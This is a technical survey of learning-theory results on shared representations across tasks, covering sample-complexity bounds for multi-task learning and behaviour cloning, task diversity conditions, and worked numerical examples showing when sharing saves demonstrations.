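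For new tasks, Aliakbarpour and colleagues assume that some shared representation allows perfect heads. They show that K + 2 examples of each source task are enough to learn a good representation, given sufficiently many tasks, and that K + 1 are not. Some half-space fits K + 1 points in general position perfectly, whatever their labels, so a sample that small gives no information about the representation. With K + 2 points, there may be no perfect fit, and the learner picks the representation under which the fewest source tasks fail. The number of source tasks this requires grows roughly like d/ε^(K+2). The new task still needs of order K/ε² examples to fit its head.

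### The 2016 simulations

Maurer and colleagues also simulated the half-space problem at a much smaller scale. They used d = 50 and K = 2 or 5, and varied T and n from 5 to 150 in steps of 5. They chose the subspace and the tasks within it at random. One learner trained shared features and heads together by gradient descent, and the other fitted each task alone with a limit on the length of its weight vector. Maurer and colleagues measured the error on 1,000 test examples per task and averaged the difference between the two learners over ten repetitions. In the transfer setting, they tested the learned features on 50 new tasks.

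Sharing gave the lower error on both the source tasks and new ones when there were many source tasks with few examples each. The learned subspace was close to the true one even for small n, provided T was large. The joint problem isn't convex, so gradient descent might have stopped at a poor solution, but the shared model's training error averaged less than 0.04 and never reached 0.1.

They then changed the conditions in three ways:

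- They added normal noise to ⟨u, x⟩ before taking its sign. The noise had the same variance as ⟨u, x⟩ itself, which reverses about a quarter of the labels. The pattern stayed the same, with a somewhat smaller advantage for sharing.
- They gave the learner five features when two were enough. This also reduced the advantage slightly. The five features can still contain the right plane, and each head merely has three unnecessary weights.
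- They gave the learner two features when the tasks needed five. Performance suffered badly, although sharing still won in the same region.

The last result follows from geometry. If the targets are spread evenly over five dimensions, the best two features leave an average error of about 0.29 on new tasks, however many source tasks there are. A learner trained on the new task alone, with 15 examples in 50 dimensions, can't get below about 0.32 because its answer has to lie in the span of those examples. With enough examples it would overtake the two-feature model, whose error can't fall below about 0.29. It is therefore safer to guess K too high than too low.

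Every task in these simulations fits the shared subspace exactly, but real tasks may not. The simulations also use one family of artificial data and only ten repetitions, so they illustrate the theory without testing it on practical problems.

Maurer and colleagues plotted the region in which their upper bound is below the lower bound and found it in "very good agreement" with the simulations. Only the shape of the region agrees. The theoretical plot uses d = 10⁵ and extends to 10¹¹ tasks and 10⁵ examples per task, whereas the largest simulation had 150 tasks and 150 examples per task. More source tasks would not close this gap, because for K = 2, even with unlimited source tasks, the corrected upper bound is never below the lower bound of Theorem 7 unless d is above about 33,000. Using the angle instead of its sine reduces this threshold to about 16,000, which is still more than 300 times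 the dimension in the simulations.

Maurer and colleagues attribute the large numbers partly to loose estimates that accumulate in both bounds. They add that a noiseless, finite-dimensional problem makes no use of two strengths of their theorems, which also hold in infinitely many dimensions and when no predictor in the class is perfect.

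## How does this become fewer demonstrations?

The theorems so far bound a predictor's error on examples like those it trained on, but a robot needs to do well over a whole run. Arora and colleagues use Theorem 2 of Maurer and colleagues to show that a policy built on a shared representation predicts the expert's actions well. They then use an older result on imitation to show that such a policy performs nearly as well as the expert over a whole run.

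### Policies, horizons and costs

A run lasts S steps, and S is called the horizon. At each step the policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to every action a in the current state s, and the robot acts accordingly. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the robot is not holding the cup it should be holding. The expected cost of the policy is

J(π) = E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_S, a_S)],

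where the states are those the policy itself reaches. J(π) lies between 0 and S. The learner never observes the costs. It has only the demonstrations, and it aims for a J(π) close to the expert's J(π*).

As before, h turns a state into a feature vector of K numbers, a linear head turns that vector into one score per action, and the scores become probabilities. The number of actions is |𝒜|. Arora and colleagues limit the length of every feature vector to b and require the squared weights of each head to sum to at most 1.

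### One optimisation inside another

They choose the representation that minimises

L(h) = E [ min over f in 𝓕 of ℓ_μ(f∘h) ], with the expectation over tasks μ from the environment.

The inner problem finds the best head for one task with h held fixed, and the outer problem chooses h. In practice, the learner averages over the T source tasks and uses the training loss in place of ℓ_μ. For behaviour cloning, this is the same as the joint problem. The nested form is more general because the inner problem can be any imitation method, including one in which the learner acts in the environment.

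The proof needs the inner loss to have three properties:

- With h fixed, the training loss is close to the true loss for all heads at once. The number of examples this takes may depend on the complexity of the heads but must not grow with the number of possible states. This keeps the new task cheap.
- Representations with similar features have similar lowest losses. The source tasks can then stand in for the whole environment.
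- A low loss implies that J(π) is close to J(π*). Ordinary supervised learning does not need this property, because there the prediction is the goal.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 5.1 of Arora and colleagues assumes that every expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. It also assumes that one representation h* in 𝓗 suits every task: some head on top of h* gives the expert's action a probability of at least 1 − γ in every state, with γ below 1/2. Let π̂ be the policy that results from freezing ĥ and fitting a head to n demonstrations of a new task. With probability at least 1 − δ over the source data,

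E J(π̂) − E J(π*) ≤ S²(2γ + ε_gen),

ε_gen = c G(𝓗(X))/(T√n) + c′ b√(|𝒜|/n) + c″√(ln(4/δ)/T).

The expectations are over new tasks and their demonstrations, and c, c′ and c″ are constants. The terms of ε_gen are the representation, head and confidence terms of Theorem 2.

The proof first bounds the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives the expert's action. Theorem 2 applies almost directly, except that a head returns |𝒜| scores instead of one number. The noise sum for a linear head is the inner product of its weight matrix with a matrix of random sums, so it is largest when the weight matrix points along that random matrix. This gives Q′ ≤ √|𝒜|, which is why the number of actions appears in the head term. The learned policy's expected log loss is therefore at most ε_gen above the lowest achievable loss, which is itself at most −ln(1 − γ) ≤ 2γ.

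The second step uses the log loss to bound the policy's extra cost. A policy that gives the expert's action probability p departs from the expert with probability 1 − p, and 1 − p ≤ −ln p. So the average chance of a departure, in the states the expert visits, is at most the log loss. If that chance is ε per step, a run of S steps contains a departure with probability at most Sε. A departure adds at most S to the cost of the run, so the extra cost is at most S²ε. For example, a policy that departs once in a thousand steps can have a cost up to 10 higher than the expert's over 100 steps.

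This S² describes compounding errors: after one mistake, the robot may go wrong at every remaining step.

Two details make the theorem weaker than it looks. Theorem 2 assumes a loss of at most 1, while the log loss here can reach about 1.4b when b is large, so the "constant" c″ has to grow with b. And b cannot be small. With weights of total length 1, no action can have a probability above

1 / (1 + (|𝒜| − 1) exp(−b√(|𝒜|/(|𝒜| − 1)))).

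With five actions and b = 1, this is 0.43, so the assumption that γ is below 1/2 fails. Reaching γ = 0.01 requires b ≥ 5.4. Since S² multiplies γ, longer runs need a smaller γ and so a larger b. For S = 100, keeping 2S²γ below 1 requires b to be about 10.

### Does n count demonstrations or state-action pairs?

In this theorem the two numbers are equal because Arora and colleagues keep only one random step from each demonstration, which makes the examples independent. With 100-step demonstrations, this discards 99% of the data. They remark that one can use all the pairs in practice, although the pairs are then not strictly independent.

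In the worst case, the discarded pairs add no information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual bound on the rate of mistakes does not improve with longer demonstrations, even with only two candidate policies, because the steps of a run depend on each other. For instance, 100 steps of a robot holding still amount to one example.

Real runs are usually more varied. In *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) study a squared loss and data in which moments depend less on each other the further apart they are. They prove that under those conditions, dependence raises the minimum amount of data their bound needs to hold but not the error beyond that point, so nearly every pair counts as a separate example.

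### Working the numbers

For a finite class 𝓗, Massart's lemma bounds the Gaussian average by b√(2nT ln|𝓗|). Requiring the error terms, multiplied by S², to add up to at most ε gives

T ≥ c₁ (S⁴/ε²) max(b² ln|𝓗|, ln(4/δ)) and n ≥ c₂ S⁴b²|𝒜|/ε².

The expected extra cost on a new task is then at most 2S²γ + ε. (The printed corollary mistakenly omits the factor of 2.) The corresponding bound for a task learned alone is of order S⁴b² max(ln|𝓗|, |𝒜|)/ε² demonstrations.

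Set the constants to 1, and let S⁴b²/ε² = 100, ln|𝓗| = 5,000 and |𝒜| = 5.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of a task learned alone | 500,000 |
| Demonstrations of a new task, representation frozen | 500 |
| Source tasks | 500,000 |
| Demonstrations of all source tasks together | 250,000,000 |

Each new task needs a thousandth of the demonstrations that learning it alone would, a saving of 499,500. But the source data have to exist first, and it takes 501 new tasks to save more demonstrations than they contain. The bound requires as many source tasks as learning one task alone requires demonstrations, so the source data contain about as many demonstrations as learning n tasks separately would take. The break-even point is therefore close to n.

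The factor of 100 is also optimistic. The guarantee is trivial unless ε is below S, the largest possible cost, and with five actions b has to exceed 1.24. These conditions limit the example to runs of at most eight steps. For S = 100, b = 10 and ε = 10, the factor is 10⁸ instead of 100. A new task then needs 500 million demonstrations, or 500 billion if learned alone. The ratio is still a thousand, but both numbers are too large to collect in practice.

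Arora and colleagues concede that this comparison of upper bounds is only qualitative. *World Action Planner* (2026) gives a lower bound for separate learning in an extreme case where the tasks share nothing and each expert may follow any deterministic policy. The demonstrations are divided among the tasks, and with N for each task, the extra cost is at least of order 1/N, up to its maximum. For learning from rewards instead of demonstrations, *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound for sharing that lies below a lower bound for separate learning.

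### What log loss changes

The baseline for learning a task on its own has improved a lot since 2020. Foster and colleagues analyse the same behaviour cloning with log loss, but treat a whole run as one example.

The log loss of a policy, summed over a demonstration, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy produces that run, apart from a term that is the same for all policies. As *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) writes out, the extra term comes from the environment's own transitions, which the policy does not control. Minimising log loss therefore means choosing the policy under which the n observed runs are most probable. These runs are independent, so standard theory for maximum likelihood applies. If the class Π of policies contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

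D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs. It is the sum of (√P − √P′)² over all possible runs, where P is a run's probability under the learned policy and P′ is its probability under the expert.

For a deterministic expert, D² is at least a quarter of the probability that the learned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because their runs coincide until the first departure. So the learner's unfamiliar states cause no extra difficulty. Let J_max be the largest possible cost of a run. A run with a departure costs at most J_max more, which leads to

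J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8 J_max ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If every step can cost 1, then J_max = S and the extra cost grows linearly with the horizon. If the only cost is 1 for failing the task, then J_max = 1 and the extra cost doesn't depend on the horizon. The older argument multiplies by S twice, once for the number of steps at which the policy can go wrong and once for the cost of going wrong. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any mistake in the run directly, so they multiply only once.

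The improvement requires the policy to be the same at every step, or at least to reuse the same parameters. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to S, and the bound again grows as S². The expert also has to be deterministic. For an expert who sometimes acts differently in the same state, the bound is of order J_max√(ln|Π|/n), and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth with the horizon is then unavoidable in general. For deterministic experts too, no algorithm, even one that can consult the expert during its own runs, can do better than order S/n on every problem.

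The table compares these results for a task learned alone, with a cost of at most 1 per step and constants set to 1. The numbers are for S = 100, ε = 10, b = 10 and a class whose size has a logarithm of 5,000.

| Analysis | Demonstrations that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | S⁴b² ln\|𝓗\|/ε² | 500 billion |
| Counting single-step mistakes, expert in the class | S² ln\|Π\|/ε | 5 million |
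| Log loss over whole runs, random expert | S² ln\|Π\|/ε² | 500,000 |
| Log loss over whole runs, deterministic expert | S ln\|Π\|/ε | 50,000 |

The 2020 baseline contains S⁴ because its error falls only like 1/√n, so the factor of S² has to be squared.

With the factor of 8 restored, learning a task alone takes roughly 400,000 demonstrations when the expert is deterministic. The 2020 bound requires 500 million for a new task even after sharing, so it no longer shows any benefit from sharing when compared with this better baseline.

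A fair comparison applies the newer analysis to both sides. Suppose there are K = 10 features, so a head for five actions has 50 weights, and each weight is stored in 8 bits. The heads then contribute 277 to the logarithm. For δ = 0.05, the new bound gives 422,000 demonstrations for learning alone and 22,500 for fitting a head to a perfect frozen representation. Sharing would still reduce the number of demonstrations by a factor of 19, much less than the factor of a thousand in the 2020 comparison.

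The bound assumes that the class contains the expert, but a learned representation is never perfect. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives an example of what can happen when the assumption fails. The best available policy imitates the expert well except in a rare kind of run, where it gives each of the expert's actions a very low probability, so its log loss on those runs grows with S. The learner may then select a policy that avoids these huge losses but is wrong in many more runs. The ratio between the learned policy's error and the best policy's error grows in proportion to S, and more data do not help. So a small flaw in ĥ may matter more on long tasks, even though the bound does not depend on the horizon when the class contains the expert.

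### Continuous actions

These bounds for sharing all assume a finite set of actions, but a robot arm can move by any amount. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) explains that log loss cannot handle a deterministic expert with continuous actions. The learned action will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so counting how often they differ is useless, and we have to measure how small deviations grow instead.

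*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that nearly any regression problem, however easy, can be turned into an imitation problem whose errors compound exponentially with the horizon. Longer demonstrations do not remove the difficulty. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, which are predicting several actions at once and adding exploration to the expert's runs.

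Sharing can still help when the dynamics are simple. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) considers linear systems whose controllers share a K-dimensional representation. With d state variables and q action variables, the gap between learner and expert is at most of order Kd/(nT) + Kq/m, up to logarithmic factors. A new task therefore has to learn only Kq weights.

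### When the actions are hidden

Sometimes the learner can see the expert's states but not the actions, as in a video. Arora and colleagues handle this case with a different inner loss. The learner starts from a state the expert visited, tries an action and observes the next state. It looks for a policy whose next states resemble the expert's. The loss measures this resemblance with a class 𝒢 of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. It is the largest difference, over all functions in 𝒢, between a function's average value on the learner's next states and its average value on the expert's.

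This requires a simulator that can restart from any state. It also requires more data, because the learner tries actions at random and reweights the results by |𝒜|π(a|s). In the example with five actions, the number of source tasks rises from 500,000 to 12.5 million. A new task needs at least 25,000 demonstrations instead of 500, partly because the method uses separate demonstrations for the starting states and the next states. The guarantee still shows a saving when 𝓗 is much more complex than both 𝒢 and the heads. However, the guarantee also includes an error term of order S² that vanishes only if 𝒢 fits the environment's dynamics well.

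### A guarantee for one particular task

The 2020 theorem covers the average new task from the environment. Chan and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee for the particular task someone wants the robot to do. Their 2023 theorem concerns one chosen task. It assumes a diversity constant σ instead of random task draws. A representation's average shortfall on the source tasks must be at least σ times its shortfall on the new task.

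Their runs never end, but later rewards count less. A reward t steps ahead has weight gᵗ, so 1/(1 − g) plays the role of the horizon. The difference in value between the expert and the learned policy is at most

(2√2/(1 − g)²) √(ε_gen + 2ζ),

where ζ is the counterpart of γ. If we leave out factors for the size of the weights, the features and the loss, ε_gen is of order

√(|𝒜|/m) + (1/σ) [ Rad(𝓗(X))/(nT) + 1/√(nT) ].

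Here m and n count independent state-action pairs, not demonstrations. The part of the bound that comes from the source data shrinks as nT grows, so more data from each source task can help.

The outer square root makes the guarantee very weak. With g = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, and the factor in front of the root is about 28,000. Even if the constants are 1, the bound stays above 100, and so guarantees nothing, until m exceeds 6.4 billion pairs. Chan and colleagues also assume a deterministic expert, so they could have avoided this square root by using the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p, at least for the average over starting states.

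The source part of the bound also lacks a term for learning the source heads, which makes the bound false. Suppose each source task supplies a single pair, and 𝓗 contains one useful representation and one that gives every state the same features. If all feature vectors have the same norm, a head can fit a single pair equally well with either representation. The learner therefore cannot tell the two representations apart however many tasks it sees, yet the printed bound goes to zero as T grows. Adding a head term of order √(|𝒜|/n), as in Theorem 1, removes the contradiction.

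Chan and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments: a frozen lake, a pendulum, and two walking machines, cheetah and walker. For each, they first found how many demonstrations cloning from scratch needs to come close to the expert. With that number of demonstrations of the new task, a pretrained representation did better than cloning from scratch on cheetah and walker and about equally well on the two simpler problems. Performance generally improved with more source tasks and more data from each. Additional demonstrations of the new task helped only marginally, as expected if a simple head needs little data. The comparison shows that sharing can improve performance with the same number of demonstrations, but it doesn't directly measure how many demonstrations sharing saves.

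### The experiments of 2020

Arora and colleagues had run smaller tests with representations learned from 1 to 16 experts. Each representation was a single layer of a neural network, with a new linear head for the test task.

One environment was a combination lock with 20 steps and two actions. Each task had its own hidden combination, and one wrong action forfeited the reward for the rest of the run, as in the worst case behind the factor of S². The states also contained irrelevant random numbers. Here a representation learned from even one expert helped, and more experts always raised the average reward.

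The other environment was a simulated swimmer that had to move at a target velocity, with a different target for each task. Arora and colleagues allowed five values for each of its two controls, for 25 actions in total, and shortened the runs from 1,000 steps to 50. More experts again gave better results. But when the shared representation came from only 2 or 4 experts, learning from the new task's demonstrations alone worked better once there were enough of them, because more demonstrations of the new task cannot improve a frozen representation.

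Representations learned from enough experts also helped when the learner had to improve by trial and error from rewards, but with few experts, starting from scratch was better. The experiments were small, with five random seeds per setting, and provide little evidence about camera images or real robots. Still, 16 experts were enough for a clear benefit in problems where the theorem would require an enormous number of source tasks.

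### No demonstrations of the new task

Recent work also considers a single policy for all tasks, with no separate heads and no demonstrations of the new task. The policy has to work out from its observations what to do. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, bound its expected shortfall on a new task by an amount of order

J_max S [ √(I|𝒜| ln(|𝒜|/δ)/T) + ln(|Π|T/δ)/n ],

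plus terms for the expert's own mistakes and for imperfect training. J_max is now the largest expected reward. I is the mutual information between the task and the internal state from which the expert chooses actions, which measures how much the expert relies on knowing the particular task. As in Theorem 2, the task term falls like 1/√T, and more demonstrations per task do not reduce it.

However, one can reduce I by hiding information from the demonstrator. Zisselman and colleagues had people solve 200 computer-generated mazes, with 20 demonstrations of each. Some demonstrators saw the whole maze, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore. All the policies trained on full images, but those that copied the "blindfolded" demonstrators did better in new mazes. The same held for a real robot inserting pegs into holes. Demonstrators who had to explore showed a way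 of searching that also works in other mazes, whereas those who could see the whole maze went straight to the goal by a route that is of little use elsewhere.

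## Can more data per source task make up for having few tasks?

In the kitchen simulation, recording 10,000 demonstrations of each source task instead of 100 would not reduce the representation term in Theorem 2 of Maurer and colleagues. That term falls like 1/√T however large n is. This is puzzling because every source-task example carries some information about h.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, trace the problem to the assumption that tasks are independent draws from an environment. The example of single-pair tasks shows that no proof can improve on 1/√T using this assumption alone, so more data per task can help only if the tasks are related in some further way.

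### Structure in place of random tasks

Du and colleagues study linear representations with linear heads and a squared loss. Their source tasks can be any fixed set that meets three conditions:

- **A true shared representation.** Some h* in 𝓗 suits every task, including the new one. The output of task t is ⟨wₜ, h*(x)⟩ plus normal noise of variance σ², where wₜ is a vector of K head weights with length about 1.
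- **Input coverage.** In every direction, the inputs of each source task have at least c times the variance of the new task's inputs, for some c > 0. If the camera never tilted in the source tasks but tilts in the new one, c may be 0.
- **Task diversity.** The source heads together use all K directions of the representation.

For a unit vector v in the K-dimensional feature space, the sum Σₜ ⟨wₜ, v⟩² measures how strongly the source tasks use the direction v. The smallest value of this sum over all v measures the tasks' diversity. It equals s_K², the square of the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the heads wₜ. Over K perpendicular directions the sums add up to about T, so s_K² cannot be much above T/K. Du and colleagues require it to be at least a fixed fraction of T/K.

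Suppose K = 2 and T = 100. If half the heads are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the sum is 50 in every direction, which is the best possible. If the two groups of heads are only 10 degrees apart, the sum is 99.2 in the direction midway between them and 0.76 in the perpendicular direction. These heads still span the plane, but the learner needs about 66 times as much data to learn the perpendicular direction as well as in the first case. If all 100 heads are the same, the sum in the perpendicular direction is 0, and the learner can't learn that direction from any amount of data.

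### The rate

Theorem 4.1 of Du and colleagues bounds the excess risk on a new task by an amount of order

σ² [ dK ln(κn)/(cnT) + (K + ln(1/δ))/m ],

where κ compares the largest and smallest variances of the source inputs. The bound is an average over new heads that favour no direction strongly. Without the logarithms, and with c = 1, it is σ²[dK/(nT) + K/m]. The source part now shrinks with nT, so doubling the examples per task is as good as doubling the number of tasks. Both parts also fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n, which is possible because the loss is squared and the true predictor is in the class.

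With d = 1,000, K = 10, n = 5,000, T = 100, m = 100 and σ² = 1, the source part is 10,000/500,000 = 0.02 and the head part is 10/100 = 0.10, for a total of 0.12. Learning the new task alone has an excess risk of about d/m, so it would take roughly 8,300 examples to reach the same total. With only 100 source tasks, the linear transfer bound of Maurer and colleagues gives no guarantee.

The logarithm matters in this example. With κ = 1, it multiplies the source part by 8.5, raising it to 0.17, and learning the new task alone would then need about 3,700 examples to match the total.

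A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires n to be well above d, so it doesn't cover source tasks with fewer than d examples each, where pooling would matter most. With 5,000 examples per task and 1,000 dimensions, one could already learn each source task alone with an excess risk of about 0.2. One could even fit all 100 tasks separately and look for the ten directions their weight vectors share.

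### Why low error on diverse tasks fixes the representation

The proof shows that a representation cannot do well on diverse source tasks while missing part of h*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it goes as follows:

1. The learned combination fits the source data at least as well as the true one, and it can beat the true one only by fitting noise. Its capacity to do so is about σ² per unknown weight. The total squared difference between the learned and true predictions on the source inputs is therefore of order σ²(dK + KT).
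2. Let M be the part of h* that no linear head on ĥ can reproduce. Task t then contributes at least cn‖Mwₜ‖² to that total, where the factor c converts from source inputs to the new task's inputs.
3. Diversity gives Σₜ ‖Mwₜ‖² ≥ s_K²‖M‖². Since s_K² is about T/K, ‖M‖² is at most of order σ²K(dK + KT)/(cnT).
4. A new head with no preferred direction picks up about 1/K of ‖M‖², which is σ²[dK/(nT) + K/n]/c. Fitting the head adds σ²K/m, which is at least as large as the K/n part because the theorem assumes m ≤ cn.

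A new head may point in the direction where ĥ is worst and incur all of ‖M‖². The source part can therefore be K times larger for a particular new task, which raises the guarantee in the example from 0.12 to 0.32.

### A definition for other losses and heads

Singular values make sense only for linear heads. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define diversity directly in terms of losses. For a representation h′, they compare two shortfalls:

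- The source shortfall is the extra loss from using the best heads on h′ instead of the true predictors, averaged over the source tasks.
- The new-task shortfall is the same extra loss for the worst new head in a chosen class 𝓕₀.

The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′ in 𝓗,

new-task shortfall ≤ (source shortfall)/ν + ε.

Under this definition, any representation that does well on the source tasks also does well on every new task in 𝓕₀, up to the factor 1/ν and a small remainder ε, so a larger ν is better. The diversity constant that Chan and colleagues assumed for imitation plays the same role.

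For linear heads, ν is s_K²/T up to a constant. With two features, it is 0.5 for perpendicular heads, 0.0076 for heads 10 degrees apart and 0 for identical heads. With K features and heads of length 1, ν cannot be much above 1/K.

Let C(𝓗) and C(𝓕) be complexities, such as numbers of weights, for which the Gaussian averages of N examples divided by N are about √(C(𝓗)/N) and √(C(𝓕)/N). If the tasks are (ν, 0)-diverse, the excess risk on the new task is at most of order

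(1/ν) √( [C(𝓗) + T·C(𝓕)] / (nT) ) + √( C(𝓕)/m ),

up to logarithms. As in the finite-class argument, the T tasks share only the cost of 𝓗. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true representation and heads are in their classes and that all tasks have the same input distribution. The loss must be bounded but can otherwise be quite general, and the guarantee holds for each new task in 𝓕₀, not only on average.

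The square root makes this bound much weaker than the one for squared loss. For yes-or-no labels with linear features, the source part of their bound is (1/ν)[√(dK²/(nT)) + √(K/n)]. With the numbers above and ν = 1/K, it is 4.9, while always answering "50%" gives a log loss of only 0.69. Bringing it down to 0.1 with the same 100 tasks would take about 12 million examples of each. Their proof uses a new chain rule whose constants are explicit, unlike those in Maurer's, but large. The bound for the source tasks contains a factor of 4,096. Still, more data per task eventually brings the error down, which is impossible in Theorem 2.

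Perfect transfer can require diverse source tasks. Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, shows that for linear heads and a sufficiently rich 𝓗, transfer is perfect only if the new head is a weighted sum of the source heads. Covering every possible new head therefore takes at least K source tasks. For sequential decisions, Lu and colleagues assume that the new head is such a sum and that the training data cover the new task's inputs.

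### Nonlinear source heads can require far more tasks

With linear heads, K well-chosen source tasks are enough. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, prove that the number of source tasks needed can grow exponentially with K when the source heads are nonlinear, even if each head is a single artificial neuron.

Let the feature vectors z have length at most 1, and let each head compute max(0, ⟨z, w⟩ − 0.9) for some w of length at most 1. Such a head returns 0 unless z points within about 26 degrees of w. Suppose the source heads leave a gap, a set of directions in which they all return 0, and the true features of every input lie in it. All source outputs are then 0, so a useless representation that maps every input to 0 fits them perfectly. A new task whose w points into the gap has nonzero outputs, which no head can produce from that representation.

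To leave no gap, the source tasks' regions must cover the whole sphere of directions. For K = 10, each region covers less than 1/3,500 of the sphere, so more than 3,500 source tasks are necessary. For K = 20, more than 14 million are. More examples per task don't help, because the outputs in the gap are 0 however many one observes.

For general heads, Xu and Tewari use a version of the eluder dimension to give a lower bound on the number of source tasks needed for diversity. This dimension is the smallest number of heads such that any two feature vectors with nearly equal outputs under all of them also have nearly equal outputs under every other head. With fewer source tasks than this, ν can be as low as 2/T, so each added task may lower the guaranteed diversity.

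Xu and Tewari show that if the source tasks are diverse and use linear heads, the new task's head can be a network with several layers. The linear source tasks determine the features up to an invertible mixing, and a smooth nonlinear head can use the mixed features. Flexible source heads are risky because they can compensate for a poor representation. In Xu and Tewari's simulations, networks pretrained with nonlinear source heads gave no clear improvement over learning the new task alone, and source heads with two or three layers made the results worse.

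### Doing without a small K

The theorems so far assume that K is small and known. Du and colleagues also analyse a learner with as many features as source tasks, enough to give each task its own feature. This learner penalises large weights in both the representation and the heads instead of restricting K, which has a similar effect to Maurer and Pontil's trace-norm limit.

Let Θ be the matrix whose columns are the T source tasks' full weight vectors, and let R̄ be the sum of its singular values divided by √T. If all tasks have the same input covariance matrix C, the excess risk on a new task is at most of order

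σR̄ [ √(‖C‖₁/(nT)) + √(‖C‖_∞/m) ]

plus smaller terms, again leaving out logarithms. The new task must resemble a random mixture of the source tasks. The trace ‖C‖₁ and the operator norm ‖C‖_∞ appear in the same places as in the linear transfer bound of Maurer and colleagues, but the source part now falls with nT.

Sharing helps when the intrinsic rank of Θ is well below the effective dimension of the inputs. The intrinsic rank is the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. If the singular values for 100 tasks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weight vectors span 100 dimensions but their intrinsic rank is only about 16. With inputs spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the new task needs about 1/60 as many examples as it would alone, if there is plenty of source data.

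This works because the learned representation stretches the directions that were useful in the source tasks and shrinks the others. The new head needs larger weights to use the shrunken directions, so a limit on the size of its weights restricts how much it can use them. No direction disappears completely, so no sharp cut-off at K is needed. Du and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer neural networks with a penalty on the squared weights.

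One of the smaller terms is of order R̄²‖C‖₁/n, so adding tasks does not reduce it. In this example it is about 16,500/n if each input coordinate has variance 1, so this theorem too requires many examples of each source task.

### Trading tasks for examples

If the source heads point in random directions, a standard result on random matrices gives an s_K² of roughly (T/K)(1 − √(K/T))². For K = 10, this is 9% of the ideal value T/K with 20 tasks, 47% with 100 and 81% with 1,000. To learn the least-used direction equally well, each of 20 tasks would need about 27 times as many examples as each of 100 tasks. More data per task can therefore make up for having fewer tasks only when the number of tasks is already several times K.

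Using more tasks also helped in experiments that fixed the total amount of data. Xu and Tewari trained networks on 4,000 source labels, split among varying numbers of outputs. Networks with more outputs, and so fewer examples of each, had lower and less variable error on the new task. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn a new task from examples in their input, without fitting a head. Performance on unseen tasks improved when the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192 and the prompts per task fell from 50,000 to 6,250, keeping the total at 1.2 million.

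The outputs in Xu and Tewari's experiment all belonged to one regression problem. They point out that a single problem with many outputs can be as diverse as many separate tasks, which helps explain why a network trained only to sort images into 1,000 classes can provide useful features. By the same reasoning, a robot task that requires predicting seven joint movements has seven heads, though they may be closely related.

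### Choosing source tasks for a known target

Someone who already knows the new task does not need to cover all K directions, only the ones that task uses. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022), in *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, write the new head as a weighted sum of the source heads, w = Σₜ aₜwₜ. For linear representations, the source part of the error bound is then of order

σ²K(d + T) Σₜ aₜ²/nₜ,

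where nₜ is the number of examples of source task t. Their method chooses the weights aₜ with the smallest sum of squares and collects examples in proportion to aₜ². In an extreme case, one source task is identical to the new one and the rest use none of the same features. Collecting equally from all T tasks then takes T times as much source data as their method.

*Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds a better division of the data, in proportion to |aₜ|, the absolute value of each task's weight. Suppose N examples are divided between two source tasks with weights 0.9 and 0.3. An equal split and a split in proportion to the squared weights both make the sum Σₜ aₜ²/nₜ equal to 1.8/N. The squared-weight split saves data only by leaving out tasks with a weight of 0. Splitting in proportion to |aₜ| gives 1.44/N, the lowest possible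 value.

The best weights are then those with the smallest sum of absolute values. At most K of them need to be nonzero, because matching the K entries of the new head imposes only K equations. Using few source tasks suits robotics, where, as Wang and colleagues note, a new test environment can take weeks to set up but then produces data quickly.

The learner first has to estimate the weights, which takes some data from every source task. In theory, this exploration phase alone uses at least 10 trillion examples when d = 1,000, K = 10 and T = 100, but in practice the method works with far fewer. Wang and colleagues tested it on 160 tasks, each of which involved recognising one digit under one kind of image corruption. After an initial sample from every source task, further data for training a convolutional network could come from only ten of them. Choosing the ten at random gave an error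 of 5.7%, and choosing them by estimated weight raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Choosing by weight did at least as well as choosing at random on 149 of the 160 target tasks.

Practical methods often replace the estimated heads with a direct measure of how well tasks transfer. *Dynamic Task Vector Grouping for Efficient Multi-Task Prompt Tuning* (2025), a study of language models, selects source tasks that are similar to the target and consistent with each other. This is nearly the opposite of choosing diverse tasks, but it is reasonable when the target is known. Testing every pair of tasks requires many models. *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy* (2026) froze a representation from each of 23 brain-imaging tasks and tested it on the other 22, which took 506 models before any combinations were tried.

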